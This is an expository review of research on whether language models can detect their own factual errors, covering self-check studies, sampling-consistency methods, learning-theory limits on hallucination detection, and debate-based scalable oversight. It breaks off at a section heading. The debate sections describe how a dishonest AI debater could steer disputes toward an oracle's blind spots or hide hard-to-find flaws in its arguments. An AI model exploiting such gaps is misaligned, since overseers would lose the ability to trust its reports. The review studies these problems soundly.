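Zhang and colleagues report that ChatGPT rejected an average of 67% of its own incorrect claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. They print ChatGPT's result on the senator questions as 68.6%, but their counts give 64%, which would lower its average to about 66%. The conference version (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2024) adds LLaMA2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta, which rejected 94%.

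These results are much better than those of the biography self-check, but only the senator task tests the same ability. To check a flight, the model consults a list that the researchers supply again with the question, which is closer to checking against evidence than checking from memory. Checking a factor requires division. The flight and factor results are therefore little evidence of whether a model can catch a wrong birthplace.

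The study also didn't measure false alarms. Zhang and colleagues took claims only from wrong answers and counted how many of the false ones the model rejected. In the prime-number task, every proposed factor was wrong, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 100%. ChatGPT evidently didn't do this, since it accepted most of the false factors. GPT-4's 93% could reflect good arithmetic, a tendency to answer "no", or both. Distinguishing these would have required including correct factors among the wrong ones.

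ChatGPT rejected 64% of its false claims about senators, but only about one in six of its false claims about people in general. Some of the difference is probably because senators are relatively well documented. The rest may come from how the errors arose. The senator questions pushed the model to name someone who met two conditions, and it sometimes gave a wrong name even though it could state the correct facts about that person when asked directly. The prompt "Tell me a bio of" doesn't push the model in this way.

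When asked to think step by step before answering, the models made no errors on the senator questions, which supports this explanation. Across the three tasks, ChatGPT's error rate fell from 60% to 9% and GPT-4's from 83% to 4%. Most of the original mistakes therefore came from answering too early, and a model that reasons before it answers should make fewer of them.

A model that reasons step by step will still make some false claims, because each step has to fit the ones before it. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that there were three flights from a city when there were two, and then made up a third. GPT-4 still got 58 questions wrong when thinking step by step, and 55 of those answers contained a claim that it rejected in a new session. A longer justification gives a model more opportunities for such errors.

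### Asking a model to correct its own answer

A self-check is more useful if the model can act on it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, criticize the answer, and answer again using the criticism, for up to two rounds. Earlier papers had reported large gains from this procedure, but their experiments used the answer key to decide when to stop, so Huang and colleagues ran it both with and without the key.

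| Model | Test | First answer correct | After correction, with the answer key | After two rounds, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | School mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Common sense, multiple choice | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | Factual questions in several steps | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 | School mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | Common sense, multiple choice | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
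| GPT-4 | Factual questions in several steps | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

The key ended the process once a model reached the right answer, so the model couldn't then change it to a wrong one. The key didn't reveal the right answer, but on a multiple-choice question, being sent back showed a model that its last choice was wrong. Without the key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three quarters of the mathematics problems, and when it did change an answer, it was more likely to change a correct answer to a wrong one than the reverse.

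The harm from the procedure depends on the model and the wording of the prompt. Llama-2, another open model from Meta, fell from 62% to 36.5% on mathematics with one prompt. GPT-4-Turbo lost only half a percentage point with another, which is a single answer out of 200. GPT-3.5 fell from 26% to 25% on the factual test, but that test had only 100 questions, so the change is too small to be meaningful. No combination of model and prompt improved accuracy without the answer key.

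Huang and colleagues tested whole answers, mostly to reasoning problems, so the result doesn't transfer directly to lists of factual claims. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the wider literature up to May 2024 and reached a similar conclusion. Models can generally revise an answer well if they have reliable criticism, but producing that criticism is difficult. Criticism from a code interpreter or a search engine helps, and so does extensive training. Kamoi and colleagues found no convincing success on general tasks for models that are only prompted to criticize themselves.

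They discount several positive results. Some experiments used the answer key, as Huang and colleagues had found. Others gave the model a poor prompt for its first answer and a better one for its correction. In the paper on Self-Refine, a well-known self-correction method, some first-round prompts contained examples with wrong labels. A fair test would start from the best first answer the model can give, since otherwise the correction may only make up for the bad prompt.

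Kamoi and colleagues make an exception for tasks in which checking is much easier than answering. Their example is *Chain-of-Verification*, which Dhuliawala and colleagues introduced in 2023. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to check the facts in it, answers them, and revises the draft. In the version most relevant here, the model answers the questions without seeing the draft, so the draft can't influence the answers.

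A model can make a mistake in a list and then easily get a separate question about the same item right. If someone asks for politicians born in New York, the model has to recall people who fit that description, and it may include a few who are merely associated with the city. To check the list, it only has to answer a separate question about where each person was born.

Claim-by-claim checking often doesn't qualify for the same exception, even though it also turns one long text into many short questions. If a justification says that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, answering "Where was Marie Curie born?" requires the same fact that the model recalled when it wrote the sentence. Asking the question separately removes the influence of the surrounding text, but it doesn't make the fact easier to recall. The gain should be largest for claims that the model produced because they fitted a list or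 a conclusion, as in the senator task.

### Comparing repeated samples

Another way to check a model without outside evidence is to have it answer the same question several times and see whether it gives the same answer. A model that has learned a fact well should tend to repeat it, while one that is guessing should give different answers. *SelfCheckGPT*, which Manakul and colleagues published in 2023, applies this to longer texts. It takes a passage, generates further passages from the same prompt, and measures how far they agree with the first. For a claim $a$ and $N$ further samples, a simple version of the score is

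$$s(a) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\text{sample } i \text{ supports } a]$$

A low score suggests that the model made the claim up. If the model writes that Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize for discovering uranium, but eight of ten further samples give radium and polonium, the uranium claim scores 0.2 at most and the method flags it.

*Semantic entropy*, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, measures uncertainty about the answer as a whole. It groups the sampled answers by meaning, so that "Warsaw" and "the city of Warsaw" count as the same answer, and calculates

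$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the probability that falls on meaning $k$. If five different answers are equally likely, $H$ is about 1.61. If one answer has 90% of the probability and another has 10%, $H$ is about 0.33.

Neither formula measures whether a claim is true. If nine out of ten samples contain "uranium", the false claim scores 0.9 and the entropy is 0.33, the same as if nine had contained "polonium". The one sample with the correct element would look like the mistake. Taking more samples only gives a more precise estimate of how often the model outputs "uranium".

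Min and colleagues give an example of an error that this kind of check misses. The architect Samuel Oboh is Canadian, according to his Wikipedia page, but their verifiers accepted the claim that he is Nigerian. They attribute the mistake to a strong association between name and nationality. It occurred with the closed-book check, with a version of SelfCheckGPT that compared samples, and even with a verifier that had retrieved passages, so evidence doesn't always overcome a strong association.

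Min and colleagues got modest results from sampling overall. When a small open model made the comparisons, sampling raised F1 on InstructGPT's biographies from 61.2 for a closed-book check to 66.0, but lowered it on ChatGPT's from 52.2 to 48.4. The same model scored 78.7 and 61.9 when it read Wikipedia passages. Manakul and colleagues had found sampling almost as good as retrieval, which Min and colleagues think is because the earlier tests involved better-known subjects. Sampling did not help with PerplexityAI, because its answers hardly varied from one run to the next.

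On mathematics problems, a majority vote over samples works much better. Huang and colleagues raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 76.7% to 88.2% by taking the most common of nine answers. Debate between copies of the model reached only 83.0% with the same number of responses. Voting works if samples agree on the correct answer more often than on any one wrong answer, which is plausible when the errors are slips in arithmetic. But a widespread misconception, or a name that suggests the wrong country, pushes every sample towards the same error.

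### Tests from 2026

The models in these studies are several generations old, so the results may be weak evidence about current ones. Two papers from 2026 examine newer models, but neither involved training the models to check their own claims.

Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested five small open models on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that each invite a common misconception. Phalod took the option with the highest average probability per token as the model's answer, then asked the same model whether that answer was correct. The probability that the model assigned to "True" served as its confidence.

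Phalod compared this self-check with two measures that do not require a second question: the average probability itself and the total probability of the option's text. Each score below is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | Test | Average probability | Total probability | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
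| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthfulQA | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | ARC-Challenge | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | TruthfulQA | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | ARC-Challenge | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | TruthfulQA | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |

The self-check worked well for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on science questions. Keeping only the half of its answers with the highest self-check confidence reduced the share of wrong answers to 12%, compared with 36% when selecting by average probability. On TruthfulQA, selecting by self-check confidence left 35% wrong, while selecting by total probability left 26%. TinyLlama's score of 0.363 means it was usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. One would expect this from a model that has learned a misconception, but Phalod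 warns that the two tests differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

The ARC-Challenge result may also overstate how well self-checking works. Qwen2.5-7B didn't write the answers it judged; the scoring rule picked them, and it picked the right one only 60% of the time. Some of the errors that the self-check caught may be answers the model wouldn't have given if asked normally. The result for the DeepSeek model is hard to interpret because it is a reasoning model, but Phalod read its verdict from the first token after the question, before it had produced any reasoning. It also chose the right science answer only 28% of the time, which is close to guessing.

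Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested much stronger models from OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 families and let them reason. The tests covered three kinds of fact from 2002 to 2024: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of professional basketball games, and winning lottery numbers. The researchers asked each model to state the fact, judge a true statement of it, and judge a version with altered numbers. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they therefore measured false alarms as well as missed errors.

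| Model | Reasoning effort | States the fact correctly | Accepts the true statement | Rejects the altered one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | Low | 45% | 82% | 64% |
| GPT 5.4 | Medium | 45% | 90% | 61% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Low | 30% | 71% | 54% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Medium | 31% | 91% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 65% | 82% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Medium | 64% | 86% | 84% |

The models recognized facts that they couldn't produce. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, but it accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of altered ones. Suppose two people disagree about the score of one of these games, and one of them is right. If they ask the model about each score and its two verdicts are independent, it will accept only the true score 70% of the time, only the false one 2% of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time.

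More reasoning didn't help the OpenAI models reject false statements. Going from low to medium effort made GPT 5.4 mini much more likely to accept true statements, but also more likely to accept false ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro got slightly better at both accepting true statements and rejecting false ones. Reasoning lets a model do calculations, such as dividing one number by another, but doesn't help it recover facts it never learned, such as a basketball score. In one response about a 2002 lottery draw, the Gemini model wrote that it had no database to consult and that statements in prompts of this kind tend to be accurate, so it accepted the numbers.

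Whether these rates are good enough depends on how common errors are. Davidson and colleagues compare a verifier with the trivial strategy of always giving the likelier verdict. If a share $\alpha$ of statements is false, a verifier's overall accuracy is

$$U = (1 - \alpha)\,P(\text{accept} \mid \text{true}) + \alpha\,P(\text{reject} \mid \text{false})$$

At low effort, GPT 5.4 accepted 82% of true claims and caught 64% of false ones. If 10% of the claims in a justification are false, these rates give an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.64, or 80%, while accepting every claim would give 90%. The check would catch about two thirds of the errors, but more than 70% of the claims it flagged would be true. Most justifications contain fewer lottery numbers than this test did, so the rates for ordinary claims should be better. The same calculation applies to any self-check, but it requires the share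 of true claims accepted as well as the share of errors caught, and some studies may report only the latter.

Davidson and colleagues also trained eight smaller open models on 150 invented facts to see how the gap between recognizing and producing a fact arises. The models learned to recognize a fact before they could produce it, and when later trained on unrelated material, they lost the ability to produce it before the ability to recognize it. This gives some basis for self-checking, since a model may have seen a fact too rarely to write it correctly but often enough to recognize an incorrect version.

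However, when the researchers replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models began to state the new one but still accepted the old one. The large models had a milder form of this problem with weekly music charts. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held a given position a week earlier or later than at rejecting one picked at random from the top ten. A self-check could therefore pass an outdated claim even if the model would give the current fact when asked.

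Using a different company's model as the closed-book verifier removes only some of the shared errors. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash accepted the same false statement about share prices 3.3 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and the same false statement about basketball scores 2.3 times as often.

Davidson and colleagues altered the numbers themselves, so these experiments are not quite self-checks. A model's own mistakes are probably harder for it to reject, because the model gave each one a high enough probability to write it. A closer test would split long answers from current reasoning models into claims, have each model judge its own claims in a new session, and count both false alarms and missed errors. Min and colleagues did this with ChatGPT in 2023, and neither of the 2026 papers repeats it.

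### Errors of commitment and errors of belief

The senator task produced another case much like John P. Hale's. Asked whether a senator from North Carolina had attended Dartmouth College, GPT-4 answered yes and named Willis Smith, who never went there. When Zhang and colleagues asked about Smith in a new session, GPT-4 again answered that he had attended Dartmouth and added that he graduated in 1917.

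The claim about Hale was an *error of commitment*. GPT-4 had already answered "Yes" and had to name a senator to justify that answer, so it made a claim about Hale that it didn't repeat when it had no answer to justify. The claim about Smith was an *error of belief*, in the limited sense that the model gave the same false information when nothing in the conversation called for it. A fresh question can catch an error of commitment but not an error of belief, because the answer then comes from the same faulty memory as the claim.

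GPT-4 made both claims with equal assurance in its original answers, so nobody could tell them apart from those answers alone. If the model rejects a claim in a new session, that is a reason to check the claim again, though it may be a false alarm. Acceptance is much weaker evidence that a claim is true, because the model accepts its errors of belief as well as true claims.

The share of errors a self-check catches therefore depends on which kind of error is more common. Questions that demand an immediate yes or no seem to produce many errors of commitment, which would explain why GPT-4 rejected 74% of its false claims about senators. Biographies of obscure people seem to produce mostly errors of belief, or guesses that the model lacks the knowledge to correct, and ChatGPT caught about one in six of the errors in those biographies. A justification written after careful reasoning should contain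 fewer errors of commitment, so the errors it does contain are more likely to need outside evidence. In Willis Smith's case, an accurate biography would have been enough.

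## What theory says about detecting errors without outside labels

When a model repeats a mistaken belief, as GPT-4 did with Willis Smith, its second answer is no evidence that the first is correct. An odds calculation makes this precise.

Suppose a claim is 80% likely to be true, which is odds of 4 to 1. A verdict $v$ multiplies those odds by the rate at which the verifier gives $v$ to true claims, divided by the rate at which it gives $v$ to false ones.

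$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid v)}{P(\text{false} \mid v)} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(v \mid \text{true})}{P(v \mid \text{false})}$$

An outside verifier might reject 5% of true claims and 80% of false ones. If it rejects a claim that had an 80% chance of being true, the likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.80, or 1/16. The odds that the claim is true fall from 4:1 to 1:4, and the probability falls from 80% to 20%. If the verifier accepts the claim, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.20, and the probability rises to 95%.

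A self-check that accepts whatever the model believes would accept the claim whether it was true or false. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so repeating the question leaves the probability that the claim is true at 80%.

Real self-checks usually do a little better because some mistakes are errors of commitment. Suppose 20 of 100 claims are false, and the self-check accepts all the true claims, rejects 8 errors of commitment and accepts 12 errors of belief. An accepted claim is then true with probability 80/92, or about 87%, up from 80% before the check. A second round would accept the same 92 claims. The gain can be much smaller. Going by the rates in the biography study, acceptance by ChatGPT's self-check raised the probability that a claim was true from about 58% to about 60%.

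The calculation requires the verifier's error rates, which we can measure only on claims already known to be true or false. Learning theory offers a way to study how well a detector could perform if it never saw a labelled mistake.

### Learning from true statements alone

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, study this question with a framework from the theory of language learning, where a *language* is a set of strings. In their version, the strings are statements, and each language is the set of statements true in one possible world.

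The detector has a list of candidate worlds, $L_1, L_2, \ldots$, and can check whether a statement is true in whichever candidate it picks. It doesn't know which candidate is the real world, $K$. An adversary gives it true statements about $K$ one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, but must eventually include every true statement. The detector can also check whether the language model would produce a given statement. If $G$ is the set of all statements the model would produce, the model hallucinates when any statement in $G$ is outside $K$.

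After each statement, the detector guesses whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds *in the limit* if it makes only finitely many wrong guesses, though it does not have to identify when it has made the last one.

An example shows how this can fail. Suppose every statement has the form "the lighthouse lamp was lit on night $k$". In world $n$, the lamp was lit for the first $n$ nights and then failed for good. In one other world, it never failed. The language model asserts that the lamp was lit every night, so it is right only in the world where the lamp never failed.

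The adversary begins by repeating "lit on night 1". The lamp may have failed after that night, which would make the model wrong, so the detector must eventually answer "hallucinates". The adversary then repeats "lit on night 2" until the detector gives the same answer, moves to night 3, and continues this way forever. The whole sequence reports the lamp lit on every night, so the model is right, but the detector has answered "hallucinates" infinitely often. A detector that stopped giving that answer at night $n$ would avoid this failure, but it would be wrong forever in world $n$.

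True statements never contradict a model that claims too much. If the detector hasn't been shown a statement, the statement may be false, or the adversary may not have presented it yet.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector exists for a list of candidate worlds if and only if *identification in the limit* is possible, meaning that a learner can eventually work out which candidate is real from true statements alone. E. Mark Gold posed that problem in 1967. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) summarizes his results as ruling out identification for essentially every interesting collection that contains an infinite language.

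One direction of the proof is easy. A detector that has identified the real world can go through all possible statements in order and report a hallucination when it finds one that the model would produce but that is false in that world.

The other direction uses a working detector to build an identifier. The identifier treats each candidate world as a language model that produces exactly the statements true in that world. A candidate that lacks some true statement is ruled out when that statement arrives. A candidate that contains every true statement plus some false ones always passes this test, but the detector eventually reports that it hallucinates. Eventually, the first candidate on the list that passes both tests is the real world. A detector would therefore solve Gold's problem, so no detector can exist where that problem has no solution.

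Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 which collections of languages a learner can identify. Each language $L_i$ needs a *tell-tale*, a finite set of its statements such that no candidate containing all of them is a proper subset of $L_i$. The world in which the lamp never fails has no tell-tale, because any finite set of nights also fits a world in which the lamp failed later.

Karbasi and colleagues illustrate their negative result with a different collection, in which the $i$-th language is the set of multiples of $i$. They state that no detector exists for it, but this appears to be a mistake. The number $i$ is a tell-tale, and a learner can find the right language by taking the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen. If the real language is the even numbers, the number 2 eventually appears, and the learner's guess is correct from then on. The theorem is unaffected, but the example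 shows that impossibility depends on which languages are in the collection.

In this framework, producing true statements is easier than checking them, because a generator can be limited to cautious statements while a detector must classify whatever the model produces. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed in 2024 that, for any countable list of infinite languages, a learner can eventually produce new true statements and no false ones.

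### What labelled mistakes add

Detection becomes possible if the detector also receives false statements with labels. The adversary must now list every statement, true or false, with its correct label. The detector first answers "does not hallucinate" and checks whether the model would produce any of the statements labelled false. If it finds one, it permanently changes its answer to "hallucinates". This eventually happens for every inaccurate model and never for an accurate one. In the lighthouse example, the adversary must list "lit on night $n+1$" as false, which shows the detector that the model hallucinates. The method works for every countable list of worlds.

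Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training with human feedback. The support seems weak to the extent that it rests on this proof, because the detector doesn't generalize from labelled mistakes to new ones. It can detect a false statement by the model only after someone has labelled that exact statement. The theorem also doesn't establish how many labels this would take, and a single true statement mislabelled as false could make the detector flag an accurate model forever. Karbasi and colleagues list both the number of labels and the effect of noisy labels as open problems.

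The negative result concerns only whether a model ever makes a false statement, so a model with one mistake in a billion statements counts the same as one that is usually wrong. Deciding which claim in a justification is false is a different task. Karbasi and colleagues suggest that detecting whether the density of hallucinations exceeds some threshold may be more achievable, but they leave this for later work.

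The result also concerns the worst case, so a detector counts as failing if it fails in a single candidate world, even if it does well in all the others. In the lighthouse example, a detector that always answered "hallucinates" would be right in every world but one. The theorem does not establish how often a detector would be wrong after reading a given amount of real text.

Karbasi and colleagues respond that their simplifications mostly help the detector, which has unlimited computing power, error-free data and statements that are plainly true or false. That is a fair defence of those assumptions, but real training text has one advantage over their true-only data because it contains corrections, retractions and articles about common misconceptions, which amount to labelled false statements.

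### The dispute over inevitability

Other theorems concern whether models must make mistakes at all. In *Hallucination Is Inevitable* (2024), Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli argued that every language model will hallucinate on infinitely many inputs, whatever its design or training. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), Suzuki, He and colleagues give a slightly stronger version of the theorem but argue that it can't explain the failures people see in practice.

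The theorem rests on a *diagonal argument*. Because programs and prompts are finite strings, we can list all possible language models as $h_1, h_2, \ldots$ and all possible prompts as $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ We then define the truth so that none of the first $n$ models gives an acceptable answer to prompt $s_n$. This rules out at most $n$ answers, so every prompt still has acceptable ones, but model $h_i$ is wrong on prompt $s_i$ and every later prompt.

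The proof defines the correct answers so that every model on its list gets something wrong, and there is no reason to think that facts about Marie Curie are set this way. It also counts a program that always replies "I don't know" as hallucinating, because that program is on the list.

Suzuki and colleagues reply that an infinite set of prompts can be so rare that users almost never type one of them. Suppose prompt 1 has probability 1/2, prompt 2 has probability 1/4, and each later prompt is half as likely as the one before. If a model is right on the first 20 prompts and wrong on all the rest, it is wrong on infinitely many prompts, but a user will see an error only about once in a million prompts.

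They then prove that, with enough correct training data, some training procedure can push the probability of hallucination below any chosen level, whatever the truth is and whatever prompts people send. The procedure in the proof memorizes question-and-answer pairs and returns an empty answer to anything else. With enough data, it has memorized nearly every prompt people are likely to send.

The amount of training data the proof requires grows with the number of possible prompts and can be absurdly large. An alphabet of 27 characters allows about $4 \times 10^{28}$ prompts of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge this, and show that no procedure can do much better in the worst case without assumptions about how language works. Their aim is to show that diagonal arguments don't rule out very low error rates, not to propose memorization as a method.

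They succeed in that, and conclude that where hallucinations are a practical problem, the data or the algorithm is at fault. But no training set covers most of the questions people could ask, and that gap counts as a problem with the data, so the conclusion offers little reassurance to someone with a justification about an obscure architect. Neither theorem predicts an error rate for real models or establishes whether a model can recognize its own mistakes.

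### Uncertainty that the text hides

The odds argument assumed that the model simply believes the claim. But a model may be more or less confident in it, and the written claim usually doesn't show how confident the model is.

Let $B$ stand for the model's internal state when it writes a claim, and $V$ for its later verdict. If $V$ depends on the truth only through $B$, then

$$P(\text{true} \mid B, V) = P(\text{true} \mid B)$$

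so the verdict adds nothing for someone who knows $B$. Readers don't know $B$, however. They see only the claim, and a verdict can tell them something about the state behind it.

Suppose a model writes 100 claims, of which 80 are true. Its internal state strongly favours 50 of the claims, and 48 of those are true. It is less certain about the other 50, of which 32 are true. A reader who sees only the text should give every claim an 80% chance of being true. A self-check that reported the internal state would direct the reader to the uncertain half, which contains 18 of the 20 errors. It would also flag 32 true claims and miss the two errors the model was confident about. Those two are errors of belief in the strict sense, and the original argument still applies to them.

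This is probably the best case for self-checking, and it fits Davidson and colleagues' finding that models recognize some facts they can't produce. But reading the internal state may itself require labels. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell used sentences labelled correct or incorrect to train a classifier that separates true from false sentences based on a model's *hidden states*, the numbers it computes while processing text. Karbasi and colleagues report that the classifier did much better than methods based on the model's output probabilities.

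Labels are also needed to interpret a model's stated confidence. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence in each of 100 claims. If 90 are true, the model is well *calibrated*, and if only 60 are true, it is overconfident by 30 points. Its reports are identical in both cases, so anyone estimating its overconfidence without labels must give the same figure for both and will be off by at least 15 points in one. Wang (2026), an independent researcher, proves a general version of this in the preprint *The Verification Tax* and writes that self-evaluation provides "exactly zero information about calibration".

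In the same preprint, the confidence of three models did predict their accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.95. Confidence can therefore help in choosing which claims to check first, even if it doesn't show how many are wrong.

Wang also extends the result to a separate judge model, however capable. The result applies there only if nothing is known about how the judge's verdicts relate to the truth. Someone who has already tested the judge on labelled claims can use its verdicts on new ones, as in the odds example.

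### Asking an oracle about one disputed claim

Outside judgement is expensive, so it is useful to know how little is enough. In *debate*, a method Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a human judge. In the theory, each human judgement is a call to an oracle, and the goal is to keep the number of calls low.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prove that the number of calls need not grow with the length of the argument. In one of their protocols, a debater writes out every step of its reasoning and its opponent names one step as a mistake. The verifier checks only that step, and rejects the argument if the step is wrong or the objection if it is right. In the Curie example, the opponent would name the claim about uranium, and the overseer would look up one fact instead of seven.

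*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's work by how many bits of the debate transcript the judge must read. When the answer depends on all $n$ bits of the input and the judge may choose at random what to read, this number grows at least in proportion to $\log n$. Squaring the input size therefore only doubles the lower bound.

The saving depends on an opponent that can find the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that both debaters can predict the oracle's answers very accurately. If both hold the same false belief, as different models sometimes do, neither will dispute the claim and it will never reach the oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) objects to two further assumptions, that the debaters are equally capable and that one of them is truthful. A dishonest debater may also be able to build an argument with a flaw that is too hard for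 its opponent to find, which researchers call the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

Chen and colleagues replace the opponent with random spot-checks, which work if a few wrong answers wouldn't change the conclusion. Suppose the conclusion would change only if more than 5% of the answers behind it were wrong. If the conclusion is false, each check has at least a 5% chance of finding a wrong answer, and 60 checks will find one about 95% of the time. Their full protocols also have to confirm that the system asked the right questions. Spot-checking is less reliable for a justification in which every claim must be correct, because a single error is enough to make it fail. One random check of the Curie claims would have only a one-in-seven chance of finding the uranium error.

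*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into the rules of debate. One debater, Alice, divides her claim into smaller ones and says which are true. Her opponent, Bob, either picks one of the smaller claims to pursue or shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses.

In their example, a conclusion counts as true if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the conclusion is false, at most half the papers support it, so she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob then has at least a 1/4 chance of catching a false claim by checking one of her cited papers at random. If Alice had instead said that 50 of 99 papers supported the conclusion, a single mistake would overturn the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to rule one out.

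The debate can repeat this division several times before a human judges the last small claim. With a 1/4 chance at each of three levels, Bob catches a lie in at least one debate in 64, so a few hundred debates would very probably expose it. Dividing a claim into 99 parts three times produces 970,299 small claims, far more than anyone could check. Li, Xun and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box. The proof covers only questions that people can divide into parts without making the answer too sensitive, which may exclude many ordinary justifications.

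### When the oracle is wrong

In most of these protocols, the oracle is correct by assumption. Real judges make mistakes, and when one verdict settles the debate, a single mistake can change the result.

Random variation between judges is the easier problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for it in their protocol, which they illustrate with the question of whether caffeine helps students learn. A debater leaves a study out of its review and predicts that three quarters of human raters would call the study clearly flawed. If its opponent objects, the verifier asks a sample of raters and checks whether the share who agree is close enough to three quarters. The number of ratings needed grows with the square of $K$, a measure of how strongly small shifts in judgement affect the final answer. Even when $K$ is 1, the constants in the published protocol imply about 20 million ratings on the disputed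 step, so the protocol is impractical, although it proves that a fixed number of ratings is enough.

More ratings don't help if the judges share the same misconception, just as repeating a self-check doesn't correct an error of belief. An oracle's average error rate can also be misleading. If the oracle is wrong about 1% of questions, a dishonest debater who can steer the dispute towards one of them may win far more than 1% of the time. For this reason, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) accepts a model as a checker only if there is a limit on its chance of passing any false claim, whatever strategy the other side uses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can still work when the oracle is wrong about some subset of questions.

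Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, looks for protocols that tolerate some kinds of systematic error. Better debate rules may not be enough, though, because debate is a shortcut for a much larger evaluation in which people would judge every branch of the argument, and Irving points out that biased judges could make even that full evaluation unsafe.

Some evidence suggests that the judge's knowledge matters a great deal. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods had seemed to succeed. They found that the human evaluators had knowledge the models lacked. This advantage, which shrinks as models improve, probably contributed to the good results.

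An overseer could in principle allow for a known error rate, but the rate may be impossible to measure. Wei Dai objected in a comment on Irving's post that many of the questions people would want a human oracle to answer have no source of ground truth to test the oracle against.

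## Tests of automatic verifiers against human labels

A person can look up most factual claims in a justification, unlike the questions in Wei Dai's objection, which nobody can settle. Researchers can therefore measure a verifier's mistakes by comparing its verdicts with human labels. They need two rates, the *catch rate* (the share of false claims that the verifier flags) and the *false-alarm rate* (the share of correct claims that it flags).

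Suppose 10 of 100 claims are false, and a verifier catches 80% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 8 false claims and, on average, 4.5 of the 90 correct ones. That makes 12.5 flags, of which 64% are real errors. If a share $e$ of claims is false, the catch rate is $c$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, then

$$\text{share of flags that are real errors} = \frac{ec}{ec + (1-e)f}$$

When the same verifier checks a subject model that makes fewer false claims, a smaller share of its flags are real errors. If 1 claim in 100 is false, it flags an average of 0.8 false claims and 4.95 correct ones per 100 claims, so about 14% of its flags are real errors.

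False alarms also add up over a long text. If a verifier wrongly flags 5% of correct claims and its verdicts are independent, a fully correct text with 35 claims, about as many as ChatGPT's average biography contained, has a $0.95^{35}$, or 17%, chance of getting no flags. For 90% of such texts to get no flags, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.3%. In practice, false alarms probably cluster, since one missing page can affect several claims, so more texts would get no flags and others would get several.

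### Prompted models that read retrieved text

Min and colleagues used the simplest design, in which ChatGPT judged each claim with retrieved passages in its prompt. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) replaced ChatGPT with open models and compared their estimates of factual precision with those of the human annotators.

| Verifier | InstructGPT's biographies | ChatGPT's biographies | PerplexityAI's biographies | Sum of the three errors, in points |
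|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% | |
| Gemma | 48.8% | 60.0% | 67.3% | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3% | 56.7% | 62.5% | 13.4 |
| Qwen | 42.8% | 49.7% | 52.6% | 27.8 |
| Olmo | 67.1% | 78.4% | 82.4% | 55.6 |

Gemma was about as accurate as ChatGPT, whose three errors total 12.7 points. Qwen's score was almost exactly right for InstructGPT but 19 points too low for PerplexityAI, so a verifier can do well on one subject model and badly on another. These scores are averages, in which missed errors and false alarms cancel out. Lage and Ostermann don't report how often verdicts on individual claims were right.

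They then scored biographies by ten models, using Olmo to split the text and Gemma to check the claims. The scores correlated above 0.99 with the automatic scores that Min and colleagues had published. But GPT-4 scored 50.1%, compared with 73.1% under the original method with ChatGPT as verifier. Some of that gap may come from the way Olmo splits sentences. Either way, two verifiers can rank models almost identically and still give different verdicts on a large share of the claims.

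### A small model with the right document

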